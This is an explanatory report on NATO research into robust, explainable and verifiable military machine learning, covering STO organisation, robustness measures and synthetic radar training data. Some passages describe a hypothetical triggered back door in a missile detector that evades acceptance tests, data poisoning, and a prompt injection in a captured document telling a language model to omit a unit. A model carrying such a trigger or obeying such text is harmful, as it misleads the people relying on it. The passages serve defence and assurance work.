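# NATO research on explainable, robust and verifiable military machine learning

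## How NATO organises defence research, and the terms its studies use

In machine learning, a program adjusts its internal numbers to fit examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote. Armed forces want to use it for tasks such as finding vehicles in radar images or mines in sonar images. Before they rely on it, they need to know whether a person can find out why it gave an answer, whether it keeps working when conditions change or an enemy interferes, and how to test it well enough to be sure. NATO members do their joint research on these questions through the Science and Technology Organization (STO), a network of government laboratories, universities, companies and armed forces that also includes some partner countries.

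### Who does the work, and who pays

NATO created the STO after its 2010 Lisbon summit by merging two older research bodies, according to NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* (2023). Its origins go back to an advisory group on aerospace research that the allies set up in 1952. A Science and Technology Board of senior national research officials, chaired by NATO's Chief Scientist, governs the STO. Three executive bodies work under the board. The Office of the Chief Scientist in Brussels gives advice, and the Collaboration Support Office in Paris runs the network of national researchers. The Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) in La Spezia, Italy, is the STO's own laboratory and has two research ships.

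Teams set up by standing expert committees do most of the research. NATO STO's *CPoW 2024*, the public edition of the Collaborative Programme of Work, lists seven committees: six panels and the NATO Modelling and Simulation Group. Four of the panels matter most for machine learning. Information Systems Technology (IST) covers command systems, networks and cyber security, and Sensors and Electronics Technology (SET) covers radar, cameras and sonar. Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) studies the people who work with the machines, and Systems Concepts and Integration (SCI) studies whole systems and countermeasures. The other two panels, Applied Vehicle Technology (AVT) and System Analysis and Studies (SAS), occasionally work on the subject. NATO STO's *2024 Highlights* records that the STO created an eighth committee in 2024, for technology and science incubation, to begin work in 2025.

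About 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts take part in the panels' work, and their own countries pay for them. *Návrhy nových aktivit Organizace pro vědu a technologie NATO* (2024), a list of proposed activities for Czech experts, warns that the STO is not a grant-giving body and only exceptionally covers the costs of taking part. But the Chief Scientist opened a small grants programme in October 2024 for studies of emerging topics and for public awareness. DARPA, the US defence research agency, by contrast, pays contractors to carry out programmes it designs.

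The STO's accounts therefore show only part of the effort. NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025), from the alliance's board of auditors, puts the STO's total expenses for 2024 at EUR 45.2 million. Common funding from all members supports the Chief Scientist's office and the Collaboration Support Office. CMRE earns its income from customers, including NATO's own commands, and took in over EUR 36 million in 2024, roughly three quarters of the STO's revenue. The accounts do not include the salary of, for example, a Norwegian or Canadian radar scientist in a SET team. Such a team can generally study only what its members' home laboratories have the money and data for, which probably influences the choice of experiments more than any plan made in Brussels.

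### From proposal to report

Anyone in the network can suggest an activity, but at least four nations must back it. The responsible committee, which meets in spring and autumn, must then endorse it unanimously. Finally, the board decides by what NATO calls a silence procedure, in which the work goes ahead unless a member objects within two weeks. These rules favour subjects that several countries care about and none minds sharing. A country with an unusually good recognition system for its own aircraft, for example, has little reason to share it.

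An idea that is not yet developed enough for a larger activity goes first to an exploratory team, a small group that assesses whether that activity is worthwhile. The team does not normally need the full board's approval. It may publish a report, but its main product is often a proposal. For example, SCI-ET-065 was studying barriers to trust in complex autonomous systems at the start of 2024, and by that autumn the same panel had proposed a full group, SCI-369, on establishing and accelerating that trust.

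Research task groups produce most of the new evidence. In each group, specialists from several countries work on one problem and write a technical report. They may also run field trials or what the STO calls a cooperative demonstration of technology, in which nations try out equipment together. The rules give a group at most three years, but the work can take longer. NATO STO (2024), in its book of abstracts for the technical reports of 2023, describes the report of SCI-301, on small drones, as the outcome of four years' work.

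The STO publishes the papers from research workshops, research specialists' meetings and symposia. A specialists' meeting gathers experts on a narrow topic, while a symposium is a larger conference with keynote speeches, talks and posters. The claims in each paper are its authors' own, and publication by the STO does not make them findings of the panel. For some events, the STO also issues a technical evaluation report, which gives an overview of the proceedings.

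In a lecture series, experts spend two days teaching existing knowledge to junior and mid-career scientists, and the STO publishes their material as educational notes. These notes are often the clearest introduction to a subject but seldom contain a new experiment. Technical courses for military decision-makers need not produce a publication. The programme can also include long-term studies of how a technology might change operations, quick studies of how technology could fill a gap in current operations, and single-subject monographs still called AGARDographs, after the aerospace group founded in 1952.

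Every activity has a code, which is included in the codes of its publications. In STO-TR-SET-283, STO is the publisher, TR stands for technical report, SET is the panel and 283 is the activity's number within that panel. Meeting proceedings have MP in place of TR, and educational notes have EN. ET after the panel's name means an exploratory team, as in STO-TR-HFM-ET-356. When several panels share an activity, the lead panel comes first in the code. HFM-IST-366, for example, was an HFM-led workshop on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI.

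Different panels can use the same number, so identifying a study takes both the panel and the number. HFM-330 is about human control over AI-based systems, while SET-330 deals with algorithms that replace a human observer in camera tests.

### What the public can read

The Czech list also gives each activity's security classification. From lowest to highest, the classes are public release, NATO Unclassified, Restricted, Confidential and Secret. Participants in activities classed as Restricted or above need a security clearance, and only organisations with the right clearance can get details of those activities.

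The label NATO Unclassified misleads outsiders. Reading a document with this label requires no clearance, but the label does not make the document public. For example, every page of the STO's accounts for 2024 is marked NATO Unclassified, and the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body, still had to approve their disclosure before NATO could put them on its website.

Most work on sensors (SET) and information systems (IST) is classed as NATO Unclassified or higher. *Návrhy nových aktivit Organizace pro vědu a technologie NATO* lists 17 SET activities for autumn 2024, of which 13 are NATO Unclassified, one is Restricted and three are Secret. Of the 11 IST activities, eight are NATO Unclassified, two are Secret, and one, the panel's annual symposium on military communications, is public. These classes apply to the activities, and a report can be released more openly than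 the work behind it. The STO puts all its publicly releasable scientific publications online.

For many studies, outsiders can read only a title, an abstract or a paragraph in an annual review, and an abstract tends to give more space to what a group set out to do than to what it measured. Classified results are more likely than public ones to concern real sensors, real targets and the exact conditions in which a system fails, so the public material probably contains more simulated data and general advice.

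NATO STO's *Guidelines Peer Review V1* acknowledges that the wider scientific community does not recognise the organisation's reports and proceedings, because they are neither openly accessible nor peer reviewed (checked by independent specialists before publication). Some participants have therefore published their papers elsewhere, for example with the engineering society IEEE. The AVT panel started its own peer-reviewed journal in 2020. As a result, the best account of a NATO experiment may be a journal article by two or three members of the group that describes the methods more fully than the official report and does not mention NATO in its title.

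CMRE's research is somewhat easier to follow because the centre now keeps an open online library of more than 800 reports, papers and presentations, according to MarineLink's *CMRE Open Library is Open for Business*. Much of its older research was restricted or classified because the centre began in 1959 as an anti-submarine laboratory.

### The technical terms

A *classifier* is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. To train one, developers collect examples labelled with the right answer, say 1,000 radar images of tanks and 1,000 of trucks. A procedure then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers step by step to bring its answers on those images closer to the right ones. The trained classifier gives each class a score for a new image, perhaps 0.9 for tank and 0.1 for truck, and picks the class with the highest score. It will label a bus as a tank or a truck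 unless the developers provided for unknown objects, and answers with a score of 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten.

*Automatic target recognition* (ATR) software searches a wide scene for spots that might be objects of interest, cuts out a small image around each one, and uses a classifier to assign it a class. From one pass over a valley, it might pick out forty spots, dismiss thirty-five as rocks and trees, and label five as vehicles. Researchers often test only the classifier, on images already cut out and centred, so a high score doesn't show how many vehicles the search missed. The STO also uses ATR to mean "assisted" target recognition, where a person makes the final decision.

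*Synthetic aperture radar* makes detailed pictures at long range, through cloud and at night. The sharpness of an ordinary radar depends on the length of its antenna. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, the beam from a one-metre antenna is about 300 metres wide at a distance of 10 kilometres, far too wide to show a truck. To produce a sharper picture, an aircraft sends out pulses as it flies and records the echoes, which a computer combines as if a single antenna hundreds of metres long had received them all. In the basic mode, the smallest detail visible along the flight path is about half the length of the real antenna, here 50 centimetres, at any distance.

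A synthetic aperture radar image looks little like a photograph. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points where metal edges and corners return the signal. The cluster changes when the vehicle turns, so a classifier needs examples from many angles. Inverse synthetic aperture radar uses the movement of the target, such as a ship's roll, instead of the movement of the aircraft carrying the radar. Synthetic aperture sonar applies the same principle to sound under water.

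*Explainability* is the degree to which a person can learn why a system gave a particular output. Suppose a classifier labels an image "tank", and a second program colours the parts of the image that it calculates had the most influence on the decision. Colour on the turret may reassure an analyst, but colour on the field behind the tank suggests the classifier may have learned to associate that field with tanks, because the tanks in its training images always stood there. The second program can also be wrong about which parts influenced the classifier.

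*Robustness* is a system's ability to keep its required performance when its inputs or surroundings change. A claim that a model "is robust" therefore means little unless it specifies the change and the required performance. For example, if the user requires 90 per cent accuracy, a classifier that drops from 95 per cent on summer images to 92 per cent on snowy ones is robust to snow, but one that drops to 70 per cent is not. These results do not show how either classifier would perform in fog.

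*Distribution shift* is the most common reason for such a drop. A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs with each correct answer. If x is an image and y its true class, shift means that the probabilities P(x, y) in the training data differ from those in operational use. This can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a developer might train a system on images of clean vehicles in a desert, while the army that buys it encounters muddy vehicles under trees. The usual test doesn't reveal the problem, because developers tend to test on images held back from the same desert collection.

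An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard mathematical form, the attacker looks for a small change δ, no larger than a limit ε, such that the classifier labels the input x correctly but x + δ incorrectly. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to see. An attacker without access to the image file must alter the scene itself, for instance by fixing metal reflectors to a truck so that its radar image resembles something else. An experiment on files can show that a model has a weakness, but not whether an enemy could exploit it in the field.

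*Verification and validation* are easily confused. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification fits the intended use. For example, a contract might require a system to label vehicles in the open correctly 95 per cent of the time. A system that scores 96 per cent in the acceptance test passes verification. But if the unit that receives it needs to find vehicles under camouflage nets, the system fails validation, even though the programmers made no mistake.

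Machine learning makes both checks harder, because nobody can test every possible image and because training examples replace much of the written specification. A system that makes no errors on 300 independent test images may still have a true error rate as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and this limit holds only if the test images resemble those the system meets in use.

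### The main activities

The table lists activities that bear on explaining, attacking, testing or controlling military machine learning. NATO STO gives no starting dates for work already under way in January 2024, a category in which it includes groups that had finished and were waiting for publication. "Not stated" in the last column means that the 2024 programme gives the report's title but not its class. The evidence column is based on the form of the activity, except for IST-164, which NATO STO summarises in its abstracts, and IST-192, which it describes in its review of 2024. *NATO STO 2026 Challenges Universities to Rethink Their Role* notes that the STO has since published its programme for 2026, so newer work exists.

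| Code | Subject | Years | Kind of evidence | Full report public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IST-164 | Cyber security of uncrewed and autonomous vehicles | Report in 2023 | Framework for assessing risks | Public abstract with a link to the report |
| IST-192 | AI support for command decisions | Described in 2024 | Prototype tried in a NATO exercise | Report still forthcoming in the 2024 review; video public |
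| SET-318 | Machine learning and cognitive radar | Described in 2024 | Papers from a specialists' meeting | Proceedings exist; class not stated |
| SET-278 | Machine learning for wide-area surveillance | Began before 2024 | Research task group | Not stated |
| SET-283 | Target recognition in synthetic aperture and inverse synthetic aperture radar | Began before 2024 | Research task group | Not stated |
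| SET-330 | Algorithms as observers in the design and testing of imaging systems | Began before 2024 | Research task group | Not stated |
| SCI-359 | Camouflage, concealment and deception against AI systems | Began before 2024 | Research task group | Not stated |
| HFM-330 | Meaningful human control over AI-based systems | Began before 2024 | Research task group | Not stated |
| IST-210 | Security and assurance of military AI | From 2024 | Symposium papers | Not stated |
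| IST-215 | AI assurance and security | From 2024 | Research task group | Not stated |
| IST-221 | Defence against adversarial attacks on machine learning | From 2024 | Research task group | Not stated |
| IST-ET-127 | Explainable AI in decision support | From 2024 | Exploratory team | Not stated |
| SCI-369 | Trust in autonomous and AI systems during development, testing and operations | Planned from January 2025 | Research task group | Activity is NATO Unclassified |
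| IST-ET-131 | Monitoring responsible development of military AI, a concern of the Principles of Responsible Use in NATO's 2021 AI strategy | Planned from March 2025 | Exploratory team | Activity is NATO Unclassified |

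## What surveys and expert meetings concluded about robustness

In 2012, IST-ET-067, a NATO team studying learning techniques for manoeuvring weapon systems, named two main obstacles to the wide use of autonomous systems: defining the requirements, and verifying and validating machine learning. A decade later, Granak, Reding and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, still described verification and validation as the biggest challenge for autonomous systems.

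A review prepared for NATO's Chief Scientist covers work on AI by the alliance's Science and Technology Organization (STO) between 2010 and 2021. Many of the activities it covers were surveys or meetings, in which specialists shared what they knew without running new tests. These activities can show which problems experts in several countries have encountered and which methods they know of, but measurements are needed to show how often a particular system fails or whether a remedy works. Most of the STO's public conclusions about robustness from those years are expert judgements.

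### How robustness became a subject of its own

At first, robustness came up mainly when experts compared civilian and military technology. At IST-127, a specialists' meeting on robotics that ran from 2014 to 2016, participants observed that private companies led the development of autonomous vehicles. But military vehicles have to operate with less information, in more complicated terrain and against opponents who want them to fail.

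The task group IST-144 took up the subject through its work on software that searches video, images and text together. Dutch and Norwegian teams showed tools for finding objects in video, and a British team extracted names and relationships from documents. An American team classified social media users as likely or unlikely members of a terrorist group. The teams applied these tools to a realistic military scenario in a storyboard, which illustrates how an analyst might use them but does not measure their accuracy.

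IST-144 reported high false alarm rates on the large data sets typical of defence. False alarms are hard to avoid when real targets are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million social media accounts belong to terrorists, and that a classifier correctly labels 99 per cent of terrorist accounts and 99 per cent of other accounts. It will find 99 of the 100 terrorist accounts, but it will also flag 9,999 others, so only about one flagged account in a hundred will belong to a terrorist. On a test set with equal numbers of terrorist and other accounts, 99 out of every 100 accounts flagged by the same classifier would belong to terrorists.

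The group argued that armed forces could not trust systems that use machine learning until they could prove those systems were robust and accountable. A system is accountable if someone can document how it reached a recommendation. The group recommended that NATO establish the state of the art in both robustness and accountability.

At IST-160, a specialists' meeting in 2017 and 2018 on big data and AI for military decisions, participants concluded that AI gave high-quality support only on narrow problems, where the objects of interest have a well-defined shape or pattern. They could not see how anyone would verify and validate a system designed to adapt statistically, given the range of situations it might encounter. The code had also become too large and complex to check in a reasonable time with formal analysis, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Testing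 every input is not feasible either, because even a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 possible brightness levels for each pixel, can take 256^4096 forms, a number with almost 10,000 digits.

Participants at IST-160 recommended keeping a person involved in decisions, although they acknowledged that this can slow the reaction. This remedy works least well where commanders most want automation because, as Granak and colleagues point out, people want an automatic response especially when a person would not have enough time to react.

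Participants at the meeting also warned about "poisoned" data, which an enemy plants to make a model learn the wrong thing or give a misleading answer, and which is hard to detect. At a later workshop, IST-178, participants considered accepting data only from known sources but thought this might be too restrictive. In intelligence work, it could exclude much of the useful material, which comes from social media and other sources that nobody controls.

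Participants in a follow-up meeting, IST-173, turned these concerns into a research plan between 2018 and 2020. They wrote it as a wiki so that they could keep correcting it. They recommended research in four areas: robustness and accountability, an overall architecture for machine learning in NATO, a more systematic way to develop and deploy AI, and learning from unlabelled data. They also listed open questions, such as how to determine how much labelled data a problem requires and how to transfer a model from one application to another. Without answers, an army does not know when it has collected enough images of a new vehicle, or whether a classifier built for drones will also work on a ship.

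Cyber defence is a particularly hard case because attackers keep changing their software to avoid detection. Distribution shift is therefore normal, and a model that recognised last year's attacks may miss this year's. According to NATO STO's *STO-TR-IST-163 Deep Machine Learning for Cyber Defense*, the task group IST-163 compared current practice with the guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and assessed its limitations. The group also discussed how allies could share data, methods and models. Its original plan included joint experiments on military missions, but the public summary of its report gives no experimental results, so it does not show whether deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, makes military networks safer.

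Granak and colleagues concluded in 2022 that only limited research addressed robustness, and that changes to input data can easily compromise machine learning. They also saw a lack of research on changing how developers train, test and validate machine learning tools to make them withstand manipulation. This last point closely follows the wording of IST-144, and almost the same sentence appears in the summary of a 2021 paper by another group of NATO researchers, so the three statements do not count as independent findings.

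The complaint is also ambiguous, because "limited research" could refer to NATO's programme or to research in general. It is plausible if it refers to the programme, but harder to defend if it refers to the whole field, since universities and companies had by then worked for years on adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it the correct answers to the altered inputs.

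### The 2021 paper and task group IST-169

The symposium IST-190 covered AI in hybrid military operations, which combine electronic, cyber and information operations. *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare*, by De Marchi, Sharp and eight colleagues (2021), won its Best Paper Award. The paper says that many projects study how to manipulate machine learning, but too few study how to build systems that resist it.

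Their summary describes the aims of a research task group without giving its code. The group is almost certainly IST-169, on robustness and accountability in machine learning systems, because the Chief Scientist's review gives the same reasons for IST-169 in nearly the same words. Both texts contain the odd prediction that the documentation of accountability will grow towards "non-human" complexity.

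IST-169 began in June 2018 and was due to finish in June 2022. It planned to examine robustness both during training and in operations, and to study countermeasures to manipulation. It also planned to investigate whether commercial systems could be checked against military criteria, and which criteria should be mandatory. In August 2022, Granak and colleagues still listed the group as ongoing and promised a final technical report. No such report is easy to find on the open web, but one may exist, since many STO reports are available only with a login.

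An example from de Marchi and colleagues shows why commercial products need to be checked. They ask whether someone could train a missile detector to report nothing when it encounters one specific type of missile, and whether the model might be so large and complex that the buyer could not discover the manipulation. Security researchers call such a hidden weakness a back door. Someone with access to the training data could create one by labelling every recording of that missile "no missile". The detector would then learn to reproduce the false labels along with the true ones.

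An ordinary acceptance test might not reveal such a back door. If the test contains 100 recordings of each of 50 missile types, a detector that misses every recording of one type but finds all the others detects 98 per cent of the missiles and would pass a requirement of 95 per cent. The buyer can expose this crude back door by listing the results for each type. But a more careful saboteur could make the failure depend on a signal, such as a particular flicker that the enemy adds to its missiles' exhaust. The test recordings would not contain that signal, so the detector would pass on every type. De Marchi and colleagues therefore want suppliers to document how they trained a system, so that the buyer does not have to rely only on tests of the finished product.

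They have a similar concern about systems in operation, where military sensors feed data directly into software for fast analysis. They want sensor input to be unpredictable enough that an enemy can't anticipate what the sensors will collect and prepare false data for them. That seems sensible for a drone that can vary its route but is harder to arrange for a fixed radar station.

For accountability, they want a record, made when a decision is taken, that lets someone check later whether the decision was correct given the information available at the time. This would probably require saving at least the input, the system's output and the exact version of the model. That is harder for a system that keeps learning in use, because the version that made a recommendation may no longer exist a few days later. A system can be accountable without being robust, because these records help investigators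 after a failure but do not make the failure less likely.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

*Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024), a civilian introduction to the subject, describes robustness as the ability to maintain stable performance across varied and unexpected conditions. A military buyer also needs that performance to be accurate enough. A classifier that is right 60 per cent of the time in sun, rain and snow is stable but too inaccurate for most armies.

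To improve a model, developers need to know why its predictions are uncertain. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the data itself. If a radar image is so blurred that a tank and a truck would look the same in it, more training examples will not help. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A classifier may be uncertain about a clear image of a truck if its training data included no trucks of that type, and adding examples would reduce the uncertainty.

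One common way to separate the two is to train several models on the same task and see whether they disagree. The calculation uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

For two classes, entropy is 0 bits when a model gives one class a probability of 1, and 1 bit when it gives each class a probability of 0.5. The entropy of the models' average prediction represents the total uncertainty, and the average of their individual entropies estimates the aleatoric part. Subtracting the second from the first gives an estimate of the epistemic part.

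Suppose four models classify an image as a tank or a truck, and each gives "tank" a probability of 0.5. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part is 0. The uncertainty comes from the image, and the analyst should look for a better one. Now suppose two models give "tank" a probability of 1 and the other two give it 0. The average is still 0.5 and the total still 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is 0, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. In this case the developers need more training examples.

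A serious weakness of this method is that the models can agree on a wrong answer, which makes the calculated uncertainty low. For example, four models trained on the same desert images may all classify a snow-covered truck as a tank with high confidence. The division between the two types of uncertainty also depends on the equipment. Blur that is irreducible in a single radar image may disappear if the aircraft makes another pass from a different angle.

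### Six conditions, and how to measure them

Robustness tests can cover six conditions that a model may have to withstand: uncertain data, unfamiliar inputs from the population that the training data represents, inputs from outside that population, a shortage of data, novel situations, and adversarial action. Ben Braiek and Khomh divide robustness more simply into adversarial and non-adversarial types. The longer list is more useful for planning tests because five of its six conditions can arise without an enemy. Researchers have standard measures for most of the conditions, but each measure has gaps.

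With *uncertain data*, the user needs to know how far to trust a score. Testers can group a classifier's answers by score and compare the average score in each group with the share of right answers. If 1,000 answers have scores of about 0.9 and 780 of them are right, the classifier is overconfident by about 12 percentage points. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. A useless classifier can still have a low calibration error. If half of the test images show tanks, a program that ignores the image and always answers "tank" with a score of 0.5 has a calibration error of zero.

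*Unfamiliar inputs within the training population* are new examples of things that the training data covers. The standard measure is accuracy on images that the developers held back from training, but an average can hide failures on rare cases. If 20 out of 10,000 test images show a truck with a raised crane, a classifier that gets all 20 wrong loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Testers can also report accuracy for the worst group, but only among groups that somebody has labeled, and 20 images are too few for a precise estimate.

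For *inputs outside the training population*, the aim is usually for the system to detect that they are unfamiliar. A typical detector compares the numbers that a new image produces inside the network with those produced by the training images, and rejects the new image if the difference is too large. Testers might set the limit so that the system keeps 95 per cent of familiar images, and then count how many unfamiliar ones it rejects. The result depends heavily on which unfamiliar images they choose. A detector that rejects every civilian bus may still accept an inflatable decoy. It may also reject a muddy truck that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Users would rather know how accurate the system will be in a new place, and NATO's sonar researchers have tried to estimate this for new areas of seabed.

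A *shortage of data* affects both training and testing. Developers can train a model on 100, 200 and 400 examples and plot its accuracy to estimate roughly whether another 400 would help, assuming the new examples resemble the old ones. In testing, a model that makes no errors on only 30 images could still have a true error rate of almost 10 per cent.

The researchers in HFM-220, a workshop on simulating human behaviour for training, faced an extreme case of this shortage. They used machine learning to adapt a simulated air-combat opponent to new conditions, but they had no knowledge of how a real opponent behaves to base it on. They recognised that students might learn to fight the wrong enemy. A good score against the simulated opponent could not have ruled this out, because the simulation itself was in doubt.

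A *novel situation* can consist entirely of familiar inputs. If an enemy begins to move missiles in ordinary furniture lorries, a classifier that labels them "truck" is still correct, but a system that uses the label to rule out a threat is now dangerous. Testers can change the situation during an exercise and measure how far performance falls and how long it takes to recover. In 2022, Granak and colleagues judged that AI methods were unsuitable for some live encounters because they were slow to train and therefore slow to adapt to rapidly changing threats. An exercise can measure recovery only from the surprises that its planners thought of, so it is weak evidence of how a system would handle others.

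For *adversarial action*, the usual measure is the share of inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within a fixed limit. This usually overstates robustness, since a cleverer attack might cause more errors. For some models, mathematicians can prove that no change within the limit will alter the answer for a particular image. The proof covers only the type of change it assumes, so a guarantee against small changes to pixels does not cover metal reflectors on a truck or poisoned training data. NATO groups have also directly measured how attacks affect target recognition, which provides firmer evidence than a survey can.

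These measures also become harder to apply as a model moves from development to use. During development and testing, people know the correct answer for each image and can calculate the accuracy. In operations they often learn the answer late or never, because nobody inspects every vehicle that a drone has labelled. Operators must then rely on indirect signs, such as a rise in the number of unfamiliar images or a sudden change in how often the system reports tanks. Either sign could mean that the model is failing or that the situation has changed, for example because more tanks have arrived.

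### Combining allied models

IST-169 also planned to study how different nations' machine learning systems would interact in a federated environment, where allies connect their separate systems. This matters particularly to an alliance because systems that work well separately may not work well together.

Suppose one ally's software finds an object in a radar image, another's identifies it, and a third's predicts where it will go. Each is right 95 per cent of the time, and the final answer is right only if all three are. If their errors are independent, the probability of a right answer is:

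0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, or 85.7 per cent

If the errors are not independent, the figure can be anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent. It is 95 per cent if all three components fail on exactly the same 5 per cent of cases, and 85 per cent if they never fail on the same case, because their errors then affect 15 per cent of cases in total. The figure for independent errors is therefore close to the lowest possible.

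These limits hold only if each component is still right 95 per cent of the time inside the combined system, which may not be true. The second ally probably tested its classifier on neat, centred images, but the first ally's software may cut out images that are off-centre or include part of a wall. The classifier could then be right only 80 per cent of the time, and the whole chain could be right no more often than that. Testing the complete chain is the only reliable way to find out, and it requires the allies to share realistic data and access to their systems.

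Shared errors have the opposite effect if the three systems all do the same job and vote on the answer. With independent errors, at least two of the three are right 99.3 per cent of the time. If they all fail on the same cases, the vote is right only 95 per cent of the time, the same as a single system. Allies that train their models on the same data are more likely to get the same errors. Sharing data, which IST-173 and IST-163 both discussed as a way to improve military machine learning, could therefore make each model better but a vote between them less useful. It could also spread one poisoned data set to every member.

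Allies may mean different things by 95 per cent accuracy. One country may have tested on clear images and another on everything its sensors recorded. Granak and colleagues acknowledge that STO activities do not use approved common terms and may use language inconsistently. Multiplying accuracy figures from different nations produces a number that looks precise but means little until those nations agree on what they are measuring.

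### Models that generate text

Most of these measures suit a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of answers. A language model generates text, so it can answer the same question correctly in many ways. All six conditions still apply to language models, but several are harder to define or measure.

Researchers need to calculate uncertainty differently, for example. A model might write "the bridge is closed" on one attempt and "nobody can cross the bridge" on the next. Entropy calculated over the words would suggest high uncertainty, although both sentences mean the same thing. Researchers can instead group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy over the groups. This works fairly well for short factual answers but is much harder for a two-page summary of intelligence reports, in which 30 statements may be right and one invented. A model can also repeat the same false statement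 every time, so consistency does not prove that an answer is correct.

The boundary of the training population also becomes unclear. A developer with 2,000 labelled radar images knows what is in them, but developers train a large language model on a huge quantity of text that a military customer usually cannot inspect. The customer may not know whether a question is new to the model or whether the training text included the test and its answers. If it did, a high score shows memory more than ability.

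Language models weaken one of the review's findings from 2022. A model can often use a new instruction, a few examples or this morning's reports without further training, which helps with scarce data and novel situations. But this also lets an attacker influence the model through the text it reads. If a captured document contains a hidden instruction to leave out any mention of a certain unit, the model may follow it. This attack, called prompt injection, does not fit the usual measure of adversarial robustness. It has no obvious equivalent of a small change to pixels, because the added text can be of any length and visible to a person.

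The way errors accumulate in combined systems matters even more when a language model acts as an agent, carrying out a long task by searching, writing and using other software. If a task takes 20 steps, each step is right 95 per cent of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, the whole task succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the true figure may be much higher, but they can also build on a mistake for the rest of the task. Scoring single answers does not show which happens more often, so testers need to run whole tasks, including some in which an early step has gone wrong.

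## Experiments with simulated and synthetic training data

Recognition systems need many labelled images for training or testing, but armed forces often have the fewest images of the vehicles they most need to recognise. An army that can scan its own tanks from every side may have only a few photographs of a rival's newest tank and no radar images of it. Several laboratories in NATO countries have therefore trained systems on images computed from models of the vehicles. Unlike most of the surveys, these experiments measured how well the systems worked on real images. Accuracy ranged from below 30 per cent to about 95 per cent, partly because the training methods differed and partly because some researchers knew far more than others about the vehicles in the test.

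### Why armies simulate radar images

Radar images of vehicles are expensive to collect because someone has to fly a radar past each vehicle. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, by the makers of a US collection of real and simulated images, gives this cost as the most likely reason researchers still relied on a radar collection more than 20 years old.

A vehicle's radar image changes with the viewing angle, so a few images of each vehicle are not enough for training. One image for every half degree around a tank, from three heights, would require 2,160 images. Ten turret positions would raise the number to 21,600, and showing the tank both with and without its spare fuel drums would double that to 43,200. A different radar would require a new set of images.

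In a simulation, the developer can turn the turret or remove the fuel drums with almost no effort, and every image comes with the right label. The developer can also vary the background so that the network does not learn to rely on it.

NATO researchers discussed radar target recognition at meeting SET-080 in 2004. Recognition programs of that period often compared a new image with a library of stored examples, and simulation could fill gaps in the library. Today's neural networks use their examples differently but need even more of them.

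### From a vehicle model to a trained network

Some of the most detailed public experiments come from Scalian DS, a French company that develops the radar simulator MOCEM for the French defence ministry. This is national research outside NATO's programme. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) describe each step from the vehicle model to the final test.

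They first downloaded three-dimensional models of ten vehicles from the internet. Each model is a mesh of small flat surfaces, to which they assigned general materials such as metal. They deliberately did not correct the models to match the vehicles in the test, since an army would seldom know a foreign vehicle that well. The model of the D7, a bulldozer, was 30 centimetres too long according to the vehicle's manual. They also mistakenly treated a wooden log on the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft gun, as metal.

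The simulator then calculates how a radar pulse bounces off the model. A flat plate sends a strong echo back only if it faces the radar. Two surfaces that meet at a right angle, such as the side of a hull and the ground, return the pulse over a wider range of directions, and three that form a corner do so over a wider range still. MOCEM searches the mesh for these shapes and calculates the echo from each with its own formula.

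The echoes add up as waves. In simplified form, the signal from one small patch of the scene is:

S = Σ aₖ exp(−4πi Rₖ / λ)

Here aₖ is the strength of echo k, Rₖ is the distance from the radar to the point that caused it, and λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, moving one of two equal reflectors 0.75 centimetres further away lengthens the pulse's round trip by 1.5 centimetres, or half a wavelength. If the two echoes previously reinforced each other, they now cancel, and a bright spot disappears from the image. A small error in a vehicle model can therefore matter much more in a radar image than in a photograph.

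MOCEM first produces an ideal image, without blur or noise. The researchers then applied the radar's known characteristics and added noise and a background to make it a realistic radar image. They simulated each vehicle at half-degree steps around the full circle and from three heights, producing 21,600 images of the ten vehicles. The work took two weeks on two ordinary computers.

The network then trains on these images, which the researchers change at random each time it goes through the set. They vary the sharpness, noise, ground brightness and vehicle position, and delete some of the brightest points. This technique, *domain randomisation*, aims to make the simulated images so varied that real ones fall among them. For example, the average ground echo varies by 15 decibels, a factor of about 32, because nobody can know in advance how strongly the ground around an enemy vehicle will reflect.

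Finally, the researchers test the trained network on measured images, none of which were in its training data. The drop in accuracy from simulated to measured images is called the *synthetic-to-measured gap*. It results from a distribution shift that the developers introduced by choosing simulated training data.

### The MSTAR and SAMPLE datasets

Most public experiments use measured images from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a US collection from the 1990s. The usual test covers ten types of vehicle, among them Soviet-designed tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. The training set has 3,671 radar images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees, and the test set has 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. The images show the vehicles from almost every direction.

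Networks trained on MSTAR's measured images often classify 95 per cent or more of the test images correctly. But the training and test images show mostly the same individual vehicles, with the same equipment, in the same places. A network could score well by recognising patches of ground, so it may be less accurate on a vehicle of the same type elsewhere.

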